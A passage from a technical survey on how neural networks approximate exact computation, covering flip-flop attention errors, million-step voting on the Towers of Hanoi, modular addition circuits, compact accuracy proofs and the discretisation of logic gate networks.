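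Sparse attention instead removes most of the competing items. If a head keeps only the k highest scores and the right item is among them, that item competes with at most k − 1 others, however long the list is. With k = 10, a lead of 5 is enough to give it a weight of 0.94. In *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025) found on eight tasks that models with this kind of attention can learn much faster than those with full attention and generalise at least as well. Fixed patterns, such as attending only to nearby items, did not have these benefits. Their theory and comparisons cover inputs like those in training, so they don't show that top-k attention works on much longer inputs.

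### A memory of one bit

In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested lookups on almost the simplest task that needs memory. A string consists of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" does nothing, and "read" must be followed by the bit stored last. After *write 0, ignore 1, write 1, ignore 0, read*, the correct next bit is 1.

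Their training strings had 256 instructions, of which about 80 per cent were "ignore" and 10 per cent each "write" and "read". They tested the networks on two kinds of string that were rare in training. Sparse strings had 98 per cent "ignore" instructions, so the stored bit was often far back. Dense strings had only 10 per cent "ignore" instructions, so the networks had many outdated writes they could confuse with the latest one. Each test included about 350,000 reads.

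The standard transformer in the study had six layers and 19 million weights, and Liu and colleagues trained it 500 times from different starting points. Apart from a few failed runs of shallow or badly tuned networks, their transformers made no errors on strings like those in training. On the sparse and dense strings, they made scattered errors, and the number varied widely between runs and even within a single run. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had 133,000 weights and trained for a twentieth as many steps, but it made no errors in any of 100 runs.

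Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for a way to eliminate these errors. Adding a loss term that rewards concentrated attention reduced the errors by a factor of about ten, and randomly blanking half of the input features during training reduced those on sparse strings by a factor of about a hundred, but neither method eliminated them. Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings worked best, and 6 of 25 such runs had no errors. If the reads are treated as independent, zero errors in 350,000 reads shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate on strings of the kind tested is below about one in 117,000.

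Dispersion can explain errors when the stored bit is far back, but not all errors on dense strings, where the bit is usually close. Some heads with sharpened attention put nearly all their weight on the wrong write. In another test, a one-layer network trained on 500-symbol strings processed an 834-symbol string with only two writes. Early positions attended to the correct write, but the last positions attended entirely to recent symbols that held no information. Hard attention would make the same mistake, because the wrong items had the highest scores. Liu and colleagues suspect that such glitches cause some of the factual errors of large language models, but they did not test this directly.

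Later designs change how scores depend on position. *TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) discards every item whose score is zero or less, then counts distance only among the remaining items and favours the nearest. A long run of "ignore" instructions therefore takes no weight and does not push the last write further away. The paper compares this design with eight others in four-layer networks, and all nine scored 100 per cent on ordinary strings. For five of the nine, the table gives the percentage of strings answered correctly, averaged over four runs. Rotary encoding is the usual position method in current language models, and the Forgetting Transformer learns how quickly to discount earlier items.

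| Design | Sparse strings | Dense strings |
|---|---|---|
| No position information | 99.97 | 0.15 |
| Learned code for each position | 90.6 | 27.4 |
| Rotary encoding | 72.8 | 100 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 93.4 | 100 |
| Threshold relative attention (TRA) | 100 | 100 |

The design of Opper and colleagues fits the task closely, since "the nearest relevant item" is the rule for a flip-flop. Their results show that models with attention can avoid the errors, at least on these tests. *PaTH Attention* (2025) takes a more general approach, in which every symbol between two positions can alter the score that links them. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, this lets a transformer track some changing states that ordinary transformers cannot.

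In *First Passage Attention* (2026), one-layer networks with rotary encoding failed a flip-flop test in all 15 runs, while the Forgetting Transformer and the new design passed in all 15. A pass allowed an error rate of up to 1 per cent, which is far from exact. Liu and colleagues' construction for an ordinary transformer uses two layers, so having only one layer may have contributed to the failures. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) notes that state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, can represent the original task exactly with finite precision. It proposes a harder version in which the network must also restore earlier values.

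### Errors over many steps

A rare error matters more when a task has many steps that depend on one another. If each step fails independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the result, the chance of completing T steps without a failure is (1 − p)^T. At an average of one error per thousand steps, the chance is 37 per cent for a thousand steps and practically zero for a million. A 90 per cent chance of completing a million steps requires an error rate of about one in ten million.

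Language models have some protection against drift because they write their intermediate results as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If the correct token's probability drifts from 0.98 to 0.95 but remains the highest, choosing the most likely token removes the drift, as a threshold after every step would. This doesn't help when a wrong token is the most likely, because the next step receives it in the same form as a correct one. Correcting a wrong choice takes additional information, such as a check or a second attempt.

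In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used repeated attempts. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

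For every move, the system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. In the worst case all the wrong answers agree with one another, and the vote then picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

where p is the error rate of a single answer. Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution:

| Required lead k | One error in 1,000 | One error in 100 |
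|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 99.9999% | 98.9% |

The lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, provided voting happens after every small step. Long answers rarely match in full, so with one error per 100 moves, voting on blocks of a thousand moves would take more than 10,000 times as much computation as voting on single moves.

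GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was around one in a thousand, and Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was only partly true. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. Before filtering, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance. The system therefore discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since about one in ten long answers was wrong. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one on some move, more votes make the error more likely.

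The model's instructions also included the strategy, so the experiment tested whether it could follow an algorithm rather than find one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program would solve the puzzle and that it remains unknown which real tasks can be divided into steps this small. Voting makes failure unlikely but doesn't rule it out, so the system isn't exact even though this run had no errors.

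## Modular addition: approximate inside, exact at the output

Addition modulo a small prime p has few enough inputs that a computer can test a network on all of them. Flip-flop strings are far too numerous for that, and random tests can't prove that a network never makes a mistake on them. In modular addition, the task is to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. For p = 113, the inputs 100 and 20 give 7. Each input is a whole number from 0 to 112, so there are 12,769 pairs.

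In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of these pairs. The network quickly memorised its training pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it learned the rest as well. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

By the end of training, the average loss on the unseen pairs was 0.00000024, low enough to prove that the network answered all of them correctly. The loss on one pair is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to the right answer. If the network gives a wrong answer the highest probability, q is at most ½, so the loss is at least 0.69. A single mistake among the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs would therefore make the average at least about 0.00008, over 300 times the actual figure.

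### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the network computes the sum. It represents each number as a point on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so consecutive numbers are k/113 of a turn apart. The computation has three steps:

1. The first layer turns a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. The attention and ReLU layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, following identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
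3. The last layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

Adding 113 to a number moves it around the circle by whole turns, so its position depends only on its remainder mod 113. The network repeats the computation at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores.

The trained weights carry out these steps only approximately. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with that sum, the loss fell to about a fifth, so the remaining 5 per cent had been increasing the loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

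### Why one frequency is not enough

In exact arithmetic, a single frequency would always give the right answer. But at k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers on either side of it score cos(2π/113), a margin of only about 0.0015. An error of 0.0008 in each score could reverse the order.

No other single frequency does better, because 113 is prime and so some wrong answer is always just one step, 1/113 of a turn, from the right one. At k = 14, it is the answer that is off by 8, since 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn. Adding a second frequency can separate this answer from the right one. At k = 35, being off by 8 means 35 × 8 = 280 steps, which is two full turns plus 54 steps. That puts the wrong answer nearly half a turn from the right one, where its cosine is −0.99.

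With equal weights on the network's five frequencies, the smallest margin grows as follows:

| Frequencies | Smallest margin | Closest rival is off by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0015 | 8 |
| 14, 35 | 0.045 | 16 |
| 14, 35, 41 | 0.67 | 55 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | 0.76 | 16 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.41 | 16 |

With all five frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.59. The right answer still scores highest if each score is off by up to 1.2, which is more than 1,500 times the error allowed with one frequency. The trained network weights its frequencies unequally, so its margins differ somewhat from these.

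The frequencies depend largely on chance. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency. It also notes that an earlier theorem, which derives the frequencies from maximising the margin, assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113.

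### Clocks and pizzas

The second step of the computation multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention makes such products easy because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention weights so that only the ReLU layer could combine the inputs nonlinearly. Networks trained this way on p = 59 used a different method, which they named the pizza to distinguish it from the method Nanda's group found, which they named the clock.

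The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at half the summed angle, and the ReLU layer then doubles that angle. The score of answer c is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7, and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the method can't tell them apart, although their sums are 8 and 10.

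When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the ideal formula always picks the right answer. But for p = 59 the first factor can be as low as 0.027, which cuts the margin on a single circle from 0.0057 to 0.00015. Real networks are not precise enough to reliably resolve a margin this small. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8 per cent of the pairs right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another, so using several circles corrects many of the errors made with one.

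In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a second correction. They trained 151 networks of this type, each to 100 per cent accuracy on all 3,481 pairs. In the network they studied most closely, the clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the final scores, compared with 86 per cent for the pizza formula. The clock formula fits better because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This adds a term to the right answer's score that is largest when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza method is weakest.

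Networks can therefore compute the same function exactly through quite different approximate computations. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised ReLU networks built from cosine waves, square waves or a mixture of the two all reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons goes to infinity. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In this algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, such as every eighth number for k = 14, and only the right answer is in all the sets. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others.

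### Proofs shorter than a full test

Running a network on every input proves its accuracy, but the number of inputs soon becomes too large. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) look for proofs that need less computation. A program uses the weights and an explanation of how the network works to compute a lower bound on its accuracy. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the bound drops but still holds.

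They tried this on a simpler task than modular addition, picking the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million inputs. Their one-layer attention networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copy whatever gets the most weight. The table gives averages over 151 networks:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
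|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Check groups of inputs together, assuming the worst within each | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |

The second proof works because softmax attention takes weighted averages. If the network is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on the more varied inputs made from the same numbers. The proof therefore takes about four million times less computation than the full test, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guaranteed accuracy is another 25 points lower.

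Only the full test could have proved one of these networks exact, and probably few of them were, because an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent means an average of about 13,000 wrong answers per network. Gross and colleagues also found that when they simplified several of the weight matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless, even though the actual combined error was small.

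Yip and colleagues applied the approach to the ReLU layer of the pizza networks, which earlier work had only tested from outside. Let s be half the summed angle and t the angle of answer c. A neuron with phase φ computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)) and contributes to the score of c in proportion to cos(t + 2φ). If there were a neuron at every phase, their total would be an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

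The right-hand side is the clock's score, up to a constant. A real layer has 512 neurons shared among a few frequencies, and each neuron acts as one rectangle in an approximation of the integral. Over all inputs, the error was 3 to 5 per cent of the integral's average size.

Yip and colleagues bound the error without running the network on the inputs, using the fact that the slope of the relevant curve is never more than 2. Each rectangle's error is then limited by its width and its distance from the neuron's phase. This gives a bound of 48 to 70 per cent, more than ten times the real error, because the proof can't account for errors cancelling between neighbouring rectangles. The bound applies to the layer's output and doesn't establish how many final answers are right.

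Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain guarantees on the final answers, for a related task. Their networks take two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. The proof has three parts:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explained algorithm perfectly. Because of the algorithm's symmetry, the margin is the same for every input, and a single run is enough to find it.
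2. It bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
3. It counts an input as correct if the margin is larger than that distance.

This is the margin argument from the first section, with the correct scores taken from the idealised network. Testing all 14,400 pairs directly took 2.20 seconds, while covering them by proof took 0.75 seconds, and the time saved should grow with larger groups. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, and 100 per cent for one network that Wu and colleagues show in detail. It gave no guarantee for about half of the networks, although direct testing found them accurate. Many of these did not follow the explained algorithm.

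People have so far written such proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this manual work as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates the related task of finding smaller circuits in image networks that provably agree with the full network over a whole region of inputs, though the circuit and the network could still both give the wrong answer.

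### Addition inside language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, and some of them also use circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. All three represent a number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line that tracks its size. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build the same kind of representation for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles.

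The circles make up for imprecise representations. A straight line fits GPT-J's representations of the numbers closely (R² = 0.997), but neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that even a small error can give the wrong sum. For sums below 100, adding numbers by their positions on the line gives the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J is right more than 80 per cent of the time.

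The same periods help explain GPT-J's mistakes. If the four circles had equal weight, an answer off by 1 would score 2.9 below the right one, but an answer off by 10 would score only 0.19 below it, because the two answers are in the same place on three of the four circles. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in over 70 per cent of cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that failed carrying caused these errors and suspect that they come from the step that reads the answer off the circles.

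Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, one neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Each adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. They could classify 91 per cent of the most important neurons as heuristics of this kind. This account partly overlaps with the one based on circles, since a neuron that responds to every tenth sum is both a heuristic and part of a circle with period 10. On problems the model got wrong, Nikankin and colleagues found no shortage of relevant heuristics, but together these added slightly less to the right answer's score than on problems it got right, so the margin was probably too small.

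A language model may not use modular addition even when the task is modular. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary addition mechanism, then converts 14 to February. A group of 28 neurons in one layer does much of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82 per cent of the month questions correctly, and most errors came when the answer wrapped past the end of the year. The model could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

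None of these mechanisms is exact even within the range tested, and they are probably less accurate outside it. All the periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 are in the same place on every circle. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal state for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model's probabilities for 14 and 114 both rose. GPT-J also represents three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones. The models are small by current standards, and larger ones may use other algorithms.

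All three studies used numbers short enough to fit in a single token, so they don't show how a model carries from one token to the next in a longer sum. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines how a model adds several numbers and writes out the sum token by token. The model's internal states cluster around the ten possible digits, and the errors are concentrated between clusters, where a small shift is enough to change the digit.

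## Logic gate networks: smooth training, Boolean circuit

A logic gate network trains as a smooth function, and a fixed rule then converts it into a Boolean circuit, which is made of gates such as AND and XOR and handles only zeros and ones. It is designed to avoid the kind of analysis researchers needed to find out how a transformer adds modulo 113. They had to take the trained weights apart, and the formula they recovered described the computation only approximately. Every operation in a Boolean circuit is exact, but the circuit can still give wrong answers, and the conversion can change answers that the smooth version got right.

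### Sixteen gates per neuron

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design. Each neuron takes its two inputs from randomly chosen neurons in the previous layer, and this wiring stays fixed. Training changes only which gate each neuron computes. There are 16 possible gates, because a gate can output 0 or 1 for each of the four input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11.

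Gates have no slopes for gradient descent to follow, so during training each one becomes a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1:

| Gate | Formula |
|---|---|
| a AND b | ab |
| a OR b | a + b − ab |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab |
| NOT a | 1 − a |

Each formula matches its gate when a and b are 0 or 1. For values in between, it gives the probability that the gate outputs 1 if its inputs are independent random bits that equal 1 with probabilities a and b.

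Every neuron has 16 trainable scores, one per gate. A softmax turns them into weights, and the neuron outputs the weighted average of all 16 formulas. For example, a neuron with weight 0.8 on AND and 0.2 on XOR outputs 0.8 when both inputs are 1. After training, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight, so this one would become an AND gate and output 1.

To classify images, Petersen and colleagues divide the last layer into one group of neurons per class, count the neurons that output 1 in each group and pick the class with the highest count. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a circuit of 384,000 gates reached 98.47 per cent accuracy, slightly higher than an ordinary network with 22.6 million weights. A circuit of 48,000 gates reached 97.69 per cent and took 625 nanoseconds per image on a single processor core. Converting the trained network to a Boolean circuit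 reduced accuracy on MNIST by less than 0.1 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs, their largest circuit had 5.12 million gates and reached 62.14 per cent. That circuit is discrete but not exact, since it misclassifies more than a third of the photographs, and there is no known rule for classifying photographs that it could implement exactly.

### The smooth network is not an average of circuits

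The softmax weights also define a random circuit, in which each neuron picks its gate at random, using its weights as probabilities. The smooth network's output is not, in general, equal to the average output of these random circuits.

Suppose a neuron gives equal weight to the constant gates 0 and 1, so it outputs 0.5. Two neurons in the next layer copy it, and an XOR gate compares the copies. In a Boolean circuit, whichever constant is chosen, the copies are equal and the XOR gate outputs 0. The smooth formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 because it treats its inputs as independent, even though they are copies of the same bit.

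The multilinear extension, the gap-free relaxation used earlier for Max-Cut, avoids this error by replacing every a² with a, which turns 2a − 2a² into 0. A logic gate network evaluates its neurons one after another without expanding the whole expression, so the squares remain. For binary inputs, its output equals the average over circuits if no gate's two inputs depend on the same undecided neuron. Random wiring in a deep network doesn't ensure this condition, so the guarantees for rounding multilinear functions don't apply.

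### Where the loss comes from

Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, compares the converted circuit with the best circuit that the same wiring allows. The difference in their expected loss is the sum of three gaps:

- The training gap is the loss of the trained smooth network minus the loss of the best smooth network. It is never negative.
- The relaxation gap is the loss of the best smooth network minus the loss of the best circuit. It is never positive, because the smooth networks include every circuit.
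- The discretisation gap is the loss of the converted circuit minus the loss of the trained smooth network. It can have either sign.

A small example shows why it helps to distinguish these gaps. Suppose that, for every input, the right answer is 1 in 64 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, and the loss is the squared error. The best smooth output is 0.64, with an average loss of 0.2304. The best circuit always outputs 1, with a loss of 0.36. If training finds the best smooth output by mixing the two constant gates, the training gap is zero, the relaxation gap is −0.1296 and the discretisation gap is +0.1296. Conversion raises the loss by more than half, even though it produces the best possible circuit. Conversely, a network whose neurons have all settled firmly on the wrong gates has no discretisation gap.

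*Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) further divides the discretisation gap, measured as a loss of accuracy, into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing each neuron's mixture of gates with its top gate, and the computation gap comes from replacing that gate's smooth formula with the Boolean gate. When the network's inputs are bits, the computation gap is zero because the formulas and the gates then agree in every layer. Kim therefore ran the main tests on images reduced to bits, where any gap must come from selection.

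### Near-certain gates and a wrong circuit

Gerlach proves that converting a smooth network to a Boolean circuit can be harmful even when the network has the lowest possible loss and every neuron has put nearly all its weight on one gate.

Suppose an output sums 100 neurons and the correct total is always 3. Each neuron puts 97 per cent of its weight on the constant gate 0 and 3 per cent on the constant gate 1, so it outputs 0.03. The smooth total is then exactly 3 and the loss is zero. Conversion to a discrete circuit keeps only the gate with the larger weight in each neuron, so the total becomes 0 and the squared error is 9. A circuit with any three neurons set to 1 and the rest set to 0 would give the correct total.

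Gerlach's proof uses this construction with N neurons and a target that needs m ones. Each neuron has weight m/N on the constant 1. If N is more than 2m, this weight is below one half, so conversion turns every neuron into a constant 0. The example has m = 3 and N = 100. With 10,000 neurons, each would be 99.97 per cent certain, but the total after conversion would still be wrong by 3. Therefore, no measure of how certain each neuron is can rule out a bad conversion.

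Kim shows that the conversion can shift a neuron's output by at most the weight on its other gates (0.03 here) times the largest difference between gate outputs (1). The failure occurs because a hundred such shifts can add up to 3, and in this example they all go the same way. In practice, many would partly cancel. If the totals were class scores, each off by up to 3, the right class would be guaranteed to stay ahead only if it led by more than 6.

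The theorem establishes that such a solution exists, but it doesn't show that training normally ends there. Some of the same smooth network's other perfect solutions have three neurons firmly at 1, and these convert to Boolean circuits without losing accuracy. But if all 100 neurons started with identical scores, gradient descent would give them identical updates and could only reach the bad solution. Sums of this kind are also standard in the last layer of real logic gate networks.

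### Choosing gates by their effect on the loss

The method of conditional expectations, used to round the Max-Cut probabilities, solves the problem in principle. Gerlach's rule applies this method to the neurons by giving each one the gate with the lowest expected loss, so the finished circuit's loss is no higher than the average loss of a random circuit.

In the example, a random circuit has 3 ones on average with a variance of 2.91, so the rule guarantees a squared error of at most 2.91 instead of 9. The rule sets the first 16 neurons to 0 because the remaining neurons are still expected to supply nearly 3 ones. At the 17th neuron, another 0 would lower the expected total to 2.49, while a 1 would raise it to 3.49, which is slightly closer to 3, so the rule sets this neuron to 1. The same happens at the 51st and 84th neurons (if ties go to 0), so the final total is exactly 3 and the error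 is 0.

The expected loss is easy to compute for a plain sum, but for a deep network it is an average over exponentially many circuits, so Gerlach looks for a substitute. One is the loss measured after inserting the candidate gate into the smooth network. Its error depends on how much the random circuits' outputs vary and on how far their average is from the smooth output, which is the discrepancy in the XOR example. A linear estimate takes less computation. It multiplies the change in the neuron's output by a gradient that training has already computed.

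Gerlach tested the linear estimate on CIFAR-10 with convolutional logic gate networks, which apply the same small circuit at every position of an image. The estimate predicted well how the loss would change when a neuron switched to its top gate. Its rank correlation with the real change was between 0.58 and 0.99, depending on the layer and the network. The correlation for the neuron's entropy, a standard measure of how undecided it is, was only 0.02 to 0.45.

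But picking the gate with the best estimate often made the loss worse. Switching to the top gate barely moves a neuron's output, with a median squared change of 0.0000029. For the gate with the best estimate, the median was 0.42, and a linear estimate is unreliable over such a distance. Gerlach therefore leaves the choice of gate to the softmax weights and uses the estimate only to decide when to fix a neuron, while the rest of the network keeps training. The table gives the accuracy of the finished circuits on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

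| When the gates become fixed | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, using the estimate | 66.25 | 69.34 | 60.76 |
| All at once, partway through training | 66.41 | 69.26 | 60.50 |
| Only after training | 64.63 | 67.67 | 59.29 |

Fixing gates before the end of training gained one to two percentage points, but the careful schedule did no better than fixing them all at once. Most of the benefit probably comes from letting the network adapt to discrete gates while it can still learn. The experiments don't show how far any of these circuits is from the best one, because there are too many possible circuits to search.

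### Training with one gate at a time

Other researchers make the network behave more like the final circuit from the start of training. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 by the original method and found that 49.81 per cent of its neurons were hardly closer to settling on a single gate than untrained ones. The discretisation gap also grew with depth.

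In their method, each neuron uses a single gate on every training pass. The neuron adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to its 16 scores and takes the gate with the highest result, so the chance of picking each gate equals its softmax weight. This choice has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of the smooth mixture instead, a substitution called a straight-through estimator. The method reduced the discretisation gap by 98 per cent, left no neurons undecided, and made training 4.5 times faster.

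Yousefi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noise. They prove that, for smooth mixtures, it acts like a penalty on sharply curved regions of the loss, so training favours flat regions where a small change in the weights does little harm. Kim tested this explanation by separating the noise from the use of a single gate. The table gives the largest selection gap during training, in percentage points, for six-layer networks on black-and-white MNIST digits at a temperature of 2:

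| | Mixture of all gates | One gate at a time |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 24 | 0 |
| Gumbel noise | 40 | 1.1 |

Using one gate at a time nearly eliminated the gap, and adding noise to a mixture made it larger. According to Kim, a neuron that uses a mixture can output 0.5 by blending gates that would each do badly alone, whereas a neuron that uses only one gate needs a good one. Yousefi and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 is partly consistent with this, since the gap was smaller with single gates than with noise alone. By the end of Kim's training runs, though, the mixtures had gaps of only 0.6 and 2.1 points, so on an easy task the choice of method matters less than the table suggests.

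The zero in the table is true by construction, because without noise the network already uses its top gates during training, so converting it to a circuit changes nothing on bits. The circuit can still be inaccurate, since the straight-through gradient is the slope of a different function from the one the network computes, and following it can make the network worse. When Kim trained with single gates and Gumbel noise at low temperatures, the gradient strengthened gates that had been selected by chance, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as low as 18.9 per cent. Kim's remedy, CAGE, starts with a high temperature in the gradient computation and lowers it as the neurons settle on particular gates. With CAGE, accuracy stayed above 57 per cent at every temperature setting tested, with or without noise.

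Gerlach included CAGE in the comparison on convolutional networks. CAGE reached 63.32 per cent on Compact-S, below the 64.63 per cent from ordinary training followed by conversion, and led by less than a point on the other networks. A method can therefore remove the selection gap completely and still produce a slightly worse circuit.

### Four numbers instead of sixteen

Some of the error comes from how a neuron stores its choice. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, give the example of a neuron with weight 0.4 on the gate that copies a, 0.3 on the gate that copies b, and 0.3 on OR:

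| Inputs | Neuron's output | Copy a | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron behaves most like OR, but the conversion turns it into "copy a" because that gate has the largest single weight. This can happen because the 16 gates overlap in what they do, so the weight for one behavior can be divided among several similar gates.

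Rüttgers and colleagues store the four outputs directly as trainable numbers between 0 and 1, and round each one at ½. The neuron above would then become an OR gate. Rounding always picks the gate closest to the neuron's behaviour on bits. The method also uses a quarter of the original method's memory, and in one deep network it reached the original's best accuracy in 8.5 times fewer training steps. *WARP-LUTs* (Gerlach, Våge and colleagues, 2025) also describes each gate with four numbers, using a different formula, and reaches similar accuracy to the original design on CIFAR-10.

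The benefit is clearest in deep convolutional networks. Rüttgers and colleagues trained one five times deeper than usual on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With 16 parameters per neuron, conversion to a Boolean circuit reduced test accuracy from 36.5 to 29.0 per cent. With four, accuracy fell only from 39.3 to 38.2 per cent. The gap did not close in a non-convolutional network with an unsuitable temperature in the final layer, where accuracy fell from 26.5 to 18.6 per cent with four parameters and from 26.2 to 12.5 per cent with 16.

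Choosing the closest gate for each neuron also doesn't fix Gerlach's example. Each of the 100 neurons outputs 0.03 for every input, and the closest gate to that is the constant 0, so they all still become zeros. The error comes from rounding the neurons separately, so it remains however accurately each one is rounded.

### Formulas that survive rounding

The product formulas can cause rounding errors even when every gate is fixed and only the inputs are uncertain. With inputs of 0.6 and 0.7, AND gives 0.42, which rounds to 0. But rounding the inputs first gives 1 AND 1, which is 1. Longer chains make this worse. Ten inputs of 0.9 each round to 1, but their product is about 0.35.

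Gödel logic, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, avoids the problem by using the minimum for AND, the maximum for OR and 1 − x for NOT. The minimum of 0.6 and 0.7 is 0.6, which rounds to 1 as it should. Daniele and van Krieken (2025), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, prove that for any formula built from these operations, rounding the inputs and then evaluating gives the same result as evaluating and then rounding. (They use positive and negative numbers with a threshold of zero, which is equivalent.) The proof takes one operation at a time:

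1. The smaller of two numbers is above ½ exactly when both are.
2. The larger is above ½ exactly when at least one is.
3. 1 − x is above ½ exactly when x is below it.

The only exception is a value of exactly ½, where x and 1 − x would round the same way.

This result does not cover a neuron that averages 16 gates, because rounding an average can give a different answer from averaging the rounded values. It would cover the four-number neuron of Rüttgers and colleagues if minimum and maximum replaced the products and the sum in its formula. The neuron would then be a logical formula in its two inputs and four stored numbers, and rounding the stored numbers throughout a network of such neurons would not change its rounded outputs.

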